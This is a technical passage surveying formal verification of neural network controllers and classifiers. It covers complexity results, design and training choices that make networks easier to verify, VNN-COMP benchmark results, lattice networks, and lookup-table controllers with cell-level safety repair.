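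The number of parameters (weights and constants) is by itself a poor guide to how expensive a network is to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that uses a single image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of the benchmark's properties let one pixel value vary, and others let all 150,528 vary. The parameter count is the same in both cases, but when only one value varies, the network is just a piecewise linear function of one number.

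Troxell and colleagues take this to an extreme. They put a few neurons in front of a large network so that every input in the set produces the same intermediate values. Everything after those neurons is then constant, so even interval bounds would give the exact output, however large the rest of the network is. Size still affects how long each bound takes to compute, and it matters more when the extra neurons are unstable, as they often are in practice.

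### Branches in programs and in networks

Ordinary programs also have branches, and a program with 100 "if" statements can have 2^100 paths. Programs are harder to analyse than networks in one respect. Albarghouthi notes that how many times a program's loop repeats may depend on its input in a complicated way, whereas even for a recurrent network the number is known in advance.

Programs are easier to verify than neural networks because people write their branches for a reason. A hand-written cruise controller might contain the rule "if the gap is below the safe distance, brake". This condition and the safety property both concern the gap, so an analysis tool can split into cases there and will probably find a simple argument for each. The tool can ignore branches that don't affect the gap, such as one that chooses the display units.

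In a trained network, each ReLU neuron switches on or off where a weighted sum of all its inputs crosses zero. Training put that boundary there to reduce the average error, and it need not correspond to anything in the property being verified. The neurons are so tightly coupled that the verification tool can rarely rule one out as irrelevant.

Albarghouthi describes Alan Turing's 1949 proof that a program for computing factorials was correct. Turing proved a small statement about each instruction and combined them. Proofs about networks have the same form, with bounds on neurons in place of statements about instructions. But Turing knew what each instruction was for, so he could choose useful statements to prove. A verifier has only the weights, so it computes bounds and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose.

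The contrast is not absolute, since programs can be badly written and verifiers do find some structure in networks. BICCOS learns which combinations of neuron states it can rule out, and NeuralSAT, another VNN-COMP entrant, uses clause learning, a similar technique from logic solvers. But these tools have to discover the structure during the search, which takes computing time, and they start again for each new network.

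### NP-completeness

Complexity theory also gives reason to expect that some networks will always be hard to verify. In 2017, Katz and colleagues, who developed Reluplex, showed that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a property is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for solving any one of them would give a fast method for solving every problem in NP. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired some flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem remains NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in NP, even for networks with only one hidden layer and one output.

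The small network from the worked example can be used to show why. For x between 0 and 1, its output y is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1, so requiring y = 0 forces x to act like a true/false value. Now take 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether some choice of true/false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". A single neuron can check this condition:

ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

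For inputs of 0 and 1, the neuron returns 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it fails. A network can add up one such neuron for every condition and one copy of the small network for every variable. The total is never negative, and it is 0 exactly when the inputs satisfy every condition. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the total is always above 0 could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. Most experts doubt that this is possible, but nobody has proved it impossible. This is the P versus NP question, which *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026) describes as the biggest open problem in mathematics.

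NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks, including ones built to encode logic puzzles, so it doesn't imply that a particular cruise controller is hard to verify. The difficulty comes entirely from the unstable neurons. Once a verifier fixes which of them are on, the remaining problem is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. Verifying a controller with 10 unstable neurons therefore requires solving at most 1,024 linear programs, however many stable neurons it has. Designers can choose which network to verify, so they can aim for one that is easy to verify. Some special architectures also have verification methods that are fast even in the worst case.

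Researchers have also studied how the cost depends on the numbers of inputs and layers. One verification method lists every linear piece of the network, which takes about n^(hd) steps for d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons each. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved that this method is essentially the best possible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. Under this hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables.

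The hypothesis is false. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that beats the exponential limit, with a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The stronger version of the hypothesis is therefore false too. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that results that assumed either version may still be true, but those assumptions no longer support them. Whether some method is much better than listing every piece is therefore an open question again.

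The refutation of ETH does not make verifiers faster. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will ever beat clause learning in practice.

NP-completeness does not depend on the hypothesis, and neither do some of the other results by Froese and colleagues, who show that verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single input if the number of layers is unbounded. If the numbers of inputs and layers are both fixed, listing the pieces takes polynomial time, but the exponent can still be large for a controller. With five hidden layers and three varying inputs it is 15, and 20^15 is about 3 × 10^19.

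## Network size, activation functions and training for stable neurons

In 2018, Kuper and colleagues advised keeping networks simple, with few neurons, narrow layers and ReLU activations, but this advice rested on little evidence. Researchers have since tested parts of it. They have also found another way to simplify a network, which is to train it so that fewer of its neurons are unstable. This method has no obvious counterpart in software.

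Most of the experiments use image classifiers, and in many of them the network identifies handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so the network has 784 inputs. The property is that the network gives the correct answer for every image within a distance ε of a test image, meaning that each pixel differs by at most ε on a scale from 0 to 1. The verified share is the percentage of test images for which the verifier proves this.

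### Size

A fair test of network size compares networks that perform equally well. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, although it was not their main aim. They trained digit classifiers of several sizes and gave α,β-CROWN up to 120 seconds for each of 1,000 images. Both networks below were trained with TRADES, a method that makes networks harder to fool.

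| | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.16 million | 1.9 million |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.2 | 95.7% | 96.1% |
| Verified share, ε = 0.2 | 89.5% | 2.3% |
| Average time per image | 13.7 s | 111.8 s |

Accuracy under attack is the share of images that a network classifies correctly after a 100-step search for the most harmful change. By this measure the larger network is just as robust, but α,β-CROWN can rarely prove it, so the extra parameters eliminated nearly all of the proofs while adding almost no accuracy. The two networks also differ in layout, so size may not be the only cause, but the gap in proofs is very large.

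### Depth and width

The advice to prefer many narrow layers is harder to assess, because theory gives reasons for and against it. With three varying inputs, a single layer of 100 neurons can divide the input set into at most 166,751 linear pieces, compared with 4.5 × 10¹⁵ for the cruise controller's five layers of 20. This favours shallow networks, as does the fact that bounds get looser with each layer. But Lin, Ivanov and colleagues point out in *T4V* that large layers also loosen interval bounds, because each neuron adds up more ranges.

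Some figures from Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, help to separate the two effects. They ran ERAN, a verifier that computes linear bounds without splitting into cases, on ordinary digit classifiers of different shapes. For ε = 0.01, the verified shares were:

| Hidden layers | 100 neurons per layer | 200 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.5% | 27% |
| 8 | 67% | 22.5% |

Doubling the width lowered the verified share by about 45 percentage points, while adding three layers lowered it by less than 10. The network with eight layers of 100 neurons did much better than the one with five layers of 200, as Kuper and colleagues would have predicted. But it also has fewer neurons (800 against 1,000) and less than half as many parameters, and the comparison didn't control for accuracy. These results are a good reason to avoid needlessly wide layers, but they don't show that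 a designer with a fixed number of neurons should arrange them in more, narrower layers.

### Activation functions

The advice against sigmoid would also apply to tanh, a similar S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1. One split describes a ReLU neuron exactly, but splitting a smooth curve only improves the approximation. Between z = 0 and z = 2, for example, the straight line joining the ends of the tanh curve runs up to 0.28 below it. After a split at z = 1, the largest gaps in the two halves are 0.08 and 0.04. More splits shrink the gaps further but never remove them. This is why PyRAT's developers describe their tool, another VNN-COMP entrant, as complete only for ReLU networks.

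Lack of tool support can be a more immediate problem. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) trained a network to steer a small robotic car along a road made of Lego plates. The network reads a 112-by-112-pixel camera image and returns the coordinates of the track's centre. It uses ReLU throughout, except for tanh on its two outputs. The team wanted to prove that small changes to an image move the predicted centre only slightly.

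Bukhari and colleagues tried four verifiers through a common interface. Reluplex and BaB rejected the network because it contained unsupported operations, nnenum stopped with an error, and ERAN returned "unknown". They also tried α,β-CROWN and found that it would need modification to handle networks that predict numbers instead of classes. They blame the tanh functions and the max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value from each small patch of the image.

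Both obstacles were avoidable. Because tanh is strictly increasing, an engineer can remove a tanh at the output before verification and convert the limits in the property instead. For example, tanh(z) is at most 0.5 exactly when z is at most about 0.549. Max-pooling can be rewritten with ReLUs, since the larger of a and b equals a + ReLU(b − a), although this adds neurons that may be unstable.

These repairs would probably not have been enough, however. NNV did accept the network, but when each pixel could change by 0.001, it could only place the horizontal coordinate between 9 and 107 in an image 112 pixels wide. A second version of the network, trained to satisfy the property, did so far more often in tests, but NNV's range for the coordinate was 8 to 107.

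Verifiers have since become better at handling smooth functions. α,β-CROWN can now split the range of almost any activation function and compute new bounds for each part. Kaulen and colleagues report that in VNN-COMP 2025, three tools solved all 72 problems on networks that mix ReLU and sigmoid. On networks for electric power systems, which also contain sines and cosines, α,β-CROWN solved 63 of 69. The advice to avoid smooth functions altogether is therefore out of date.

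ReLU remains the safer choice where it works equally well, because more tools support it. Bright, a new entrant in the 2026 competition, handles only ReLU activations, according to the description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce. Even the α,β-CROWN team avoided smooth functions in one of its own benchmarks, a controller for a simplified quadrotor. The real equations of motion contain sines and cosines, so the team trained a small ReLU network to imitate them. The proof then applies to the imitation, and any difference from the real equations needs separate treatment.

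### Penalising unstable neurons

Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures the network's errors. The 2018 proposal to train for ReLU stability adds a penalty for each neuron whose bounds lie on both sides of zero. For a neuron with lower bound l and upper bound u, the penalty is

−tanh(1 + l·u)

If both bounds have the same sign, l·u is positive and the penalty is close to its minimum of −1. If l = −3 and u = 3, the penalty is almost +1. Training therefore pushes the bounds to the same side of zero. The proposal reported that this made verification 4 to 13 times faster, in addition to the speedup from more zero weights.

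The penalty depends on bounds, which the training program has to recompute as the weights change. Liu and colleagues argue that it also works less well when the verifier later uses a different ε, because the bounds shift. Their alternative, neuron behaviour consistency, compares pairs of images instead. For each training image, the program searches nearby for an altered image on which the neurons behave as differently as possible. In each layer it then lists the neurons' pre-activations for the original image (v) and the altered one (v′), and computes their cosine similarity:

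(v · v′) / (|v| |v′|)

The cosine similarity equals 1 when the two lists are proportional, and then no neuron has switched between on and off. Training minimises the usual loss minus a multiple of these similarities, with more weight on the smaller layers, and also penalises differences between the network's outputs for the two images. Gradient-based training needs a smooth measure, so cosine similarity is used instead of counting switches. It is only a rough substitute, because a neuron close to zero can switch without changing the similarity much.

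The results for the 1.9-million-parameter network, which they trained with ε = 0.3, were:

| Training method | Accuracy | Verified, ε = 0.1 | Verified, ε = 0.2 | Stable neurons, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 99.1% | 94.5% | 2.3% | 17.2% |
| Standard adversarial training | 99.3% | 87.8% | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| ReLU stability penalty | 99.3% | 86.0% | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| Behaviour consistency | 99.0% | 96.6% | 46.3% | 68.7% |
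| Stability penalty and consistency | 98.8% | 96.6% | 88.5% | 78.9% |

Behaviour consistency raised the verified share at ε = 0.2 from at most 2.3% to 46.3%, and combining it with the stability penalty raised the share to 88.5%. Accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point. On the smaller networks, the combinations helped less and sometimes did more harm. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 5.7 percentage points and the verified share at ε = 0.1 fell by 11.2.

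Surprisingly, the stability penalty, which is meant to produce stable neurons, produced fewer of them than two methods that do not target stability. The penalty may have been too weak in this experiment, so the table is not strong evidence against the 2018 proposal.

At ε = 0.3, just over half of the neurons in the behaviour-consistent network were stable, while the three networks compared with it had almost no stable neurons. Even so, α,β-CROWN did not prove the property for any image. In a large network, the remaining unstable neurons are still numerous, so a designer should consider their number as well as their percentage.

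### Simplifying a network after training

Baninajjar and colleagues start from a trained network and replace its weights one layer at a time. They run a set of 200 images through the network and record every neuron's value. For each layer, a linear program then looks for the weights and constants with the smallest total absolute value, subject to three conditions on those images:

- Every neuron stays on or off as before.
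- The values in the layer change by no more than a chosen tolerance, which can be zero.
- The network still gives the correct answer.

Even with a tolerance of zero, the first layer has a lot of freedom, because only 200 images constrain each neuron's 784 weights and constant.

Smaller weights help because they narrow the range of a neuron's pre-activation. If each pixel can change by up to ε, a first-layer neuron's pre-activation can change by up to ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The linear program minimises this sum, so fewer neurons are unstable and the remaining triangles are smaller.

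With a tolerance of zero, the verified share for five layers of 100 neurons rose from 13.5% to 74.5% at ε = 0.02 and from 0.5% to 38% at ε = 0.03. Baninajjar and colleagues describe the second increase as 76 times more verified samples, which, with only 200 test images, means 76 images instead of one. Verification became up to three times faster, and accuracy on digits stayed about the same. They also applied the method to medical networks. Average accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.5% for networks that detect epileptic seizures and rose slightly, from 91.5% to 92.0%, for networks that detect irregular heartbeats.

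A more common way to simplify a network is magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights. Baninajjar and colleagues tested nine versions of a network with seven layers of 200 neurons, from which other researchers had removed between 10% and 90% of the weights. The pruned networks remained accurate but were no easier to verify than the original. This makes sense if the difficulty depends on the width of the ranges, because the smallest weights contribute the least to it. Pruning helped somewhat on the seizure networks, but accuracy dropped to 68.4% when it removed as many weights as the linear program had. The number of connections alone is therefore a poor guide to how easy a network is to verify.

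Engineers can also replace the whole network with a smaller one through distillation, in which a new network learns to reproduce the outputs of the old one. In 2019, Shriver and colleagues built a distillation tool called R4V and described the process as refactoring. The user specifies changes to the architecture, such as removing a layer or replacing an operation that a verifier doesn't support, and the tool trains the new network to match the old one. Unlike refactored code, which should behave exactly as before, a distilled network only approximates the original, so a proof about the original needs an allowance for the error, as with the reduced cruise controller. If engineers install the smaller network instead, they don't need this allowance, but they have to check that it still performs well.

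### Weights of the same sign

Lin and colleagues try to make interval bounds tighter. Suppose that p and q each lie between −0.01 and 0.01, and that a network without activation functions computes

A = p + q

B = 3p + 3q

y = 5A − 3B

Since y equals −4(p + q), it lies between −0.08 and 0.08. Interval bounds give a wider range of −0.28 to 0.28, because they allow A to reach 0.02 while B reaches −0.06. A and B actually rise together, so they partly cancel when the output subtracts 3B from 5A. If the output were 5A + 3B, nothing would cancel and the interval bounds would be exact. Lin and colleagues prove that the bounds are also exact for any number of layers without activation functions, provided that all the weights within each layer have the same sign.

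Forcing every weight to be positive would restrict the network severely, so the method adds a penalty to the loss that is nine times as strong for negative weights as for positive ones. On digit classifiers with two hidden layers, varying the strength of this penalty raised the share of images that the verifier could settle within a minute to as much as 90%. A small penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, but beyond a certain point both accuracy and robustness collapsed. In a five-layer network also trained for robustness, results varied widely between training runs when the penalty was stronger.

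### Results from VNN-COMP

The competition covers a much wider range of networks than any of these experiments. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved the following shares of some of the benchmarks, where a solution is either a proof or a counterexample:

| Benchmark | Varying inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 5 | 100% |
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 6 | 100% |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 2 to 6 | 100% |
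| Aircraft taxiing controller | 4 | 100% |
| Power systems | 22 to 402 | 91.3% |
| Image classifiers with seven layers of 250 neurons | 784 or 3,072 | 85.0% |
| Networks rewritten to be harder, and some originals | 5 to about 3,000 | 77.7% |
| Image classifiers with up to 21 layers (CIFAR-100) | 3,072 | 64.5% |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 62.5% |

The tool solved every problem in the benchmarks closest to control, all of which have six or fewer varying inputs. Some of the ACAS Xu problems once took days to solve. They now have a time limit of 116 seconds, and three tools solved all 186 of them. Most of the unsolved problems concern image classifiers.

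The table is not a reliable ranking of architectures, because the people who propose a benchmark also decide how hard it is. For the vision transformers, they removed every image that simple bounds could verify and every image on which an attack succeeded. For CIFAR-100, they removed only the images that simple bounds could verify. A solved share of about 63% therefore refers to problems selected for their difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on the image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of those problems allow only a single pixel value to vary. Time limits also differ, and are as short as 20 seconds for one benchmark.

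The share of problems a verifier solves can also mislead because some of its answers may be wrong. On CIFAR-100, NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 problems, far more than α,β-CROWN. But Kaulen and colleagues also scored the results under a rule that allowed for small rounding errors in counterexamples, and 19 of NNV's 190 answers were wrong under that rule.

The 2026 competition had 3,618 problems and 13 tools. Second place went to Vibecheck, a new verifier that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months using the AI programming tool Claude Code. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample and then computes bounds without splitting, finished ninth. Ladner and colleagues explain that it is meant partly to show which problems no longer require an advanced verifier. Verifiers are improving quickly enough that a design change needed today to get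 a proof instead of a timeout may be unnecessary in a few years.

### Whether easier networks are just simpler functions

To some extent, these training methods make networks easier to verify by making them less capable. On any set of inputs where all its neurons are stable, a ReLU network computes a single linear function. If training made every neuron in the cruise controller stable over its whole operating range, the acceleration command would be a weighted sum of the five inputs plus a constant, which engineers can design without a neural network. Similarly, the output of a ReLU network without negative weights can never fall when an input rises.

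A network that is easy to fool can also score well on verifiability, because a verifier can settle most questions about it quickly by finding counterexamples. Lin and colleagues count these as successes, so they also measured how well their networks resisted attacks. Resistance improved along with verifiability when they had not already trained for robustness, but declined somewhat on the digits when they had.

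But a simpler function can't be the whole explanation. The rewritten networks in VNN-COMP show that some of the difficulty comes from how a network represents its function, and designers can remove that part without changing the function. The digit classifiers that Liu and colleagues trained also suggest that a network can be made easier to verify with little loss of accuracy. At ε = 0.2, all four of the large networks trained with a single method had an accuracy under attack of about 96%, but their verified shares ranged from 0.2% to 46.3%.

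Simplifying a network can even make it more robust. Baninajjar and colleagues used Marabou, a complete verifier, to compare their smallest network before and after simplification. They ran 1,800 queries, each checking whether a small change to an image could make the network mistake one digit for another particular digit. Timeouts fell from 954 to 288. In 269 cases the original network could make the mistake and the simplified one provably could not, and they found no case of the reverse.

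All of this evidence concerns classifiers, for which accuracy is a reasonable summary of performance. A controller's average score in simulation may hide worse performance in rare situations, which are often the ones that matter for safety. Lin and colleagues suggest plotting verifiability against a controller's reward, but their experiments are on images. Designers would also need to check how the simplified controller handles emergencies.

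### Dependence on the verifier and the input set

Training a network for a particular verifier is like rewriting code to satisfy an analysis tool under Holzmann's rule, and the network may end up suiting only that tool. Lin and colleagues say that which property helps depends on the verification method. Same-sign weights help with interval bounds, outputs that change slowly with the inputs help tools that sample those outputs, and stable neurons mainly help tools that split on neurons.

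The choice of tool made a large difference in the competition. On the benchmark that contains the rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of the problems, PyRAT 35.0% and nnenum 10.9%. On ACAS Xu, however, both α,β-CROWN and nnenum solved every problem.

Still, some of the gains carry over to other verifiers. The networks that Baninajjar and colleagues simplified were easier to verify with all three tools they tried, which use different methods. In the ARCH obstacle task, the controller trained on sets of states was easier to verify with both CORA and JuliaReach. These changes tighten the bounds, which nearly every verifier relies on in some form. Behaviour consistency may carry over for the same reason, but Liu and colleagues tested it only with α,β-CROWN.

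The networks trained with ε = 0.3 were also easier to verify at perturbation sizes of 0.1 and 0.2. This matters for controllers because the set of states the verifier has to consider changes at every time step. A network with few unstable neurons on small sets could have many once the sets grow. Lin and colleagues add that if a controller overreacts to small changes in its inputs, a closed-loop proof is likely to fail even if the network on its own is easy to verify.

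Stability training may also help less with controllers than with image classifiers. When a controller has few enough inputs, the verifier can split the input space into small boxes, and most neurons will be stable within each box even without stability training.

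## Controllers built from lattices, lookup tables and finite partitions

Training for stable neurons does not change a network's architecture, so a verifier still has to work out which linear pieces the network has. Some researchers instead choose an architecture whose pieces an engineer can read directly from the parameters. These pieces are linear functions in a lattice network and single actions, one for each cell of a grid, in a piecewise-constant controller.

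### Two-level lattices

A two-level lattice network computes a maximum of minima of linear functions:

f(x) = maxⱼ ( min ℓᵢ(x) for i in list sⱼ )

The network has N linear functions ℓ₁, …, ℓ_N and M lists, each containing some of these functions. It takes the smallest function value in each list and returns the largest of the results. ReLU neurons can compute minima and maxima, so this is still a ReLU network, but with a fixed layout. The layout doesn't limit what the network can compute, because every continuous piecewise linear function can be written in this form.

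The small network that served to explain relaxation, whose output rises from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0, has a short lattice form for x between −1 and 1:

y = max(0, min(x, 1 − x))

Ferlez and Shoukry, in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, verify such networks by cutting the input space wherever two of the linear functions are equal. Here the functions are 0, x and 1 − x, so the cuts are at x = 0, 0.5 and 1. The order of the functions doesn't change between neighbouring cuts, so the network equals one of them on each piece, first 0, then x, then 1 − x. A linear program finds the maximum on each piece (0, 0.5 and 0.5), which proves y ≤ 0.6 without any relaxation.

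The cuts in a lattice follow directly from its parameters, whereas those in an ordinary deep network can't be listed in advance because where a neuron switches depends on the earlier layers. A lattice's N functions form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair gives at most one cut. With n inputs, the number of regions between the cuts grows no faster than N²ⁿ. If n is fixed, this is polynomial in N, and the work in each region is polynomial too. Ferlez and Shoukry conclude that verification time is polynomial in the number of neurons when the rest of the problem is fixed. They prove the same for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, where each neuron contributes one cut.

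"Everything else" includes the number of inputs, which appears in the exponent. The theorem is therefore compatible with NP-hardness for networks with one hidden layer. The hardness proof uses logic puzzles that need one input per variable, so the number of inputs grows with the puzzle.

The theorem also expresses difficulty in terms of the size of the lattice, which may be much larger than an ordinary network for the same function. Ferlez and Shoukry point out that the number of distinct linear functions in some deep networks grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A lattice has to contain all of them, so converting such a network makes it exponentially larger. A lattice does save some space by storing each linear function only once, however many separate regions use it.

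### A faster method and the competition

*Fast BATLLNN* (Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry, 2021) reduced the number of regions by using the maxima and minima directly. A maximum exceeds 0.6 only if the minimum of one of its lists does, and a minimum exceeds 0.6 only if every function in its list does. In the example, the first list contains only 0, and the second would need both x > 0.6 and 1 − x > 0.6, which is impossible. Verifying an upper limit therefore requires checking each list only once.

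Lower limits are harder. The output falls below a limit a when every list contains at least one function below a. With just two functions in each list, there are 2^M ways to choose one from each. But the conditions ℓᵢ(x) < a produce only N cuts, so the tool can go through the regions between those cuts instead. For a lattice with 64 linear functions, the largest possible numbers of regions are:

| Inputs | Cuts between pairs of functions | Cuts at the limit a |
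|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 million | 2,081 |
| 3 | 1.4 billion | 43,745 |
| 5 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 8.3 million |
| 12 | 9 × 10³⁰ | 4.2 × 10¹² |

Ferlez and colleagues report that their tool was at least 400 times as fast as the general verifiers they tried on the same lattice networks. The tool accepts only properties that limit each output separately. This is enough for a cruise controller with one output, but the tool can't check a requirement that one ACAS Xu advisory always score lower than another.

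Ferlez proposed the lattice benchmark in VNN-COMP. According to Ladner and colleagues, its networks have two inputs and 8 to 64 linear functions, all randomly generated, and the way the properties are drawn favours problems with a counterexample. Fast BATLLNN took part in 2023, but it could enter only this benchmark, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023). It did not enter in 2025, when all seven general tools that Kaulen and colleagues list attempted the benchmark.

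Many of those general tools accept only fully connected networks, so the benchmark encodes the lattice's minima and maxima as ordinary layers filled mostly with zeros. The largest of these networks have 67 million parameters, although 64 linear functions of two inputs take only 192 numbers to write down, plus the lists. A general tool has to recover structure that the designer already knew, so a lattice helps most when the verifier is built for lattices.

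There is less evidence that lattices work well as controllers than that they can be verified quickly. Ferlez and Shoukry ran a closed-loop test of whether a lattice controller keeps a linear plant inside a given set of states. But the networks, plants and sets were random, and the plants turned out not to stay inside the sets, so the test measured how fast the tool finds violations. Ferlez and colleagues cite other work that designs controllers as lattices from the start, which would avoid the conversion problem.

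### One action per cell

A piecewise-constant controller divides the space of measurements into a finite number of boxes, called cells, and issues one fixed command in each. A verifier can find the command for a whole cell by running the controller once at any point in it, without using triangle relaxations, computing bounds on neurons or splitting neurons into on/off cases.

The verifier must still approximate the plant's behavior. It takes a box of states within one cell, computes a box that contains every state the plant can reach from there under that cell's command, cuts the result along the cell boundaries and repeats. If a box crosses one boundary in each of n dimensions, it becomes 2ⁿ boxes, which is 16 for four state variables and 4,096 for twelve. To limit this growth, verifiers merge boxes that fall into the same cell, which loses some precision.

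*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) describes several earlier methods of this kind. Trainify starts with a coarse partition and refines it during training until the controller meets its requirements. BBReach fixes the partition before training on it. Several of its developers also developed a version that uses a linear function in each cell instead of a constant, which allows larger cells.

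A table with one row per cell would need 16.8 million rows to store such a controller for four measurements with 64 levels each. It would also learn slowly, because experience in one cell would not update the neighbouring cells.

### Differentiable Weightless Controllers

Kresse and Lampert (2026), in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, propose a compact alternative made of small lookup tables. In its standard form, the controller computes an action in four steps:

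1. It compares each measurement with 63 thresholds and writes a 1 for every threshold the measurement reaches. With only three thresholds, at 20, 40 and 60 metres, a gap of 50 metres would become 1, 1, 0. With 63 thresholds, the controller distinguishes 64 levels.
2. Each of 1,024 lookup tables reads six of these bits. Six bits have 64 combinations, and the table stores a 0 or a 1 for each. A second layer of about 1,024 tables reads the outputs of the first in the same way.
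3. The tables in the second layer form one group for each action, such as the torque on one joint. The controller counts the 1s in each group.
4. A final table converts each count into a command.

Training sets the table entries, which six bits each table reads and the scale of the final commands. A lookup table has no gradient, so Kresse and Lampert use an estimate that takes all the table's entries into account. Training therefore takes a lot of computation, but the finished controller needs no multiplication. On a small programmable chip, it uses two or three clock cycles and about 2 nanojoules per action. They designed it mainly for speed and low energy use, and easier verification is a side benefit.

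The design also reduces coupling. Each table in the second layer depends on at most 36 of the threshold bits, whereas a neuron in an ordinary network usually takes input from the whole previous layer. On a simulated humanoid with 376 measurements, an average of 101 had no connection to the controller, so an analyst could ignore them.

Kresse and Lampert compared their controllers with ordinary networks and with networks that use only 2 or 3 bits per number. The tasks come from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and reward a robot mainly for moving forward. The figures are median total rewards over ten trained controllers:

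| Task | Ordinary network | 2- or 3-bit network | Lookup tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,600 | 4,700 | 5,700 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,500 | 10,500 | 7,500 |
| Hopper | 2,800 | 1,900 | 3,100 |
| Humanoid | 6,200 | 6,000 | 6,100 |
| Walker2d | 5,000 | 4,700 | 5,000 |

The lookup tables match the ordinary networks on every task except HalfCheetah, where the robot still runs, but more slowly. A version with 16 times as many tables and 255 thresholds per measurement improved the score to about 10,300. This version is harder to verify because it has four times as many levels for every measurement, and therefore far more cells.

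### Repairing single cells

When a proof about an ordinary network fails, engineers usually retrain the network, as Teuber and colleagues did with their cruise controller. Retraining can change the controller's behavior everywhere, including where it was already safe, and Kresse and colleagues note that it may never produce a controller that passes verification. In a piecewise-constant controller, an engineer can change the action in one cell without changing the others.

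The right cell is hard to find because the mistake may come well before the collision. Suppose a car is 2 metres behind another and closing at 30 metres per second. Each command lasts 0.1 seconds, and full braking reduces the closing speed by 10 metres per second in that time. Even with full braking, the gap after one step would be 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5 metres, so no action in this cell prevents the crash. One step earlier, the gap was 5 metres at the same closing speed. Full braking from there gives gaps of 2.5, 1 and 0.5 metres over the next three steps, by which time the car has stopped closing.

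Kresse and colleagues introduce a repair method, ReachECO, that automates this reasoning. It computes forward from the starting states until some cell's action leads to a failure, then tries other actions in that cell. If none of them works, it goes back one step and looks for an action after which every resulting box still has a safe action. It continues backwards, looking one step further ahead each time, until it either finds an action that avoids the failure or gets back to the starting states.

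Two repairs may need different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver searches for one action per cell that satisfies all the repairs, favoring actions close to the original ones. ReachECO then resumes the forward computation from the earliest step that the changes affect. It also stores regions from which every action fails, which reduced the average running time on a small version of the cruise-control task from 163 to 29 seconds.

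The repair is a small addition to the circuit. The controller already computes whether each measurement has reached each threshold, so a few logic gates can detect when the state is in a repaired cell. The circuit then looks up a correction and adds it to the bit count. In all other cells the correction is zero. The "ECO" in the name stands for engineering change order, the chip designers' term for correcting a finished circuit with a small patch instead of redesigning it.

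Kresse and colleagues prove three theorems about the method:

- If ReachECO returns a repaired controller, that controller is safe for the stated number of steps, or forever if the set of reachable states has stopped growing.
- ReachECO always finishes, either with such a controller or with the answer "unknown".
- If it tries every action, and some controller on the same grid would pass the same safety checks, ReachECO finds a controller that it can prove safe.

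The third theorem is weaker in practice than it sounds. Trying every action is usually too slow, so the experiments use a short list of candidates, sometimes only full braking. The theorem also assumes that the constraint solver finds a solution whenever one exists. A safe controller may still fail the checks because the boxes are too loose.

### Results on three tasks

| | Cruise control | Spacecraft docking | Car and obstacles |
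|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Cells | 6,724 | 689 million | 40,000 |
| Controllers repaired or verified | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Cells changed | 91 on average | 0, 5 and 3,309 | 39 |
| Time | 2 seconds | 15 to 65 minutes | 42 seconds |

The cruise-control task comes from Teuber and colleagues. It is simpler than the ARCH one because the lead car keeps a constant speed and the only state variables are distance and relative speed. It also allows accelerations of up to 100 metres per second squared, about ten times gravity, which no ordinary car can reach. Before the repair, the five controllers crashed in 12 to 33% of simulated runs. Afterwards, ReachECO proved all five safe for an unlimited time, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. The 2 seconds in the table apply when ReachECO is given the states from which a crash is unavoidable. When it had to compute these states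 itself, with full braking as the only alternative action, it took 19 seconds and changed 153 cells.

Retraining the same controllers until they passed took 25 seconds and changed the action on 97% of the states, while ReachECO changed it on 8%. Kresse and colleagues also retrained ReLU networks using Teuber and colleagues' verifier, which took 29 minutes on average and changed the action on 48% of the states. The ReLU networks were different controllers to begin with, so only the first comparison isolates the effect of the repair method.

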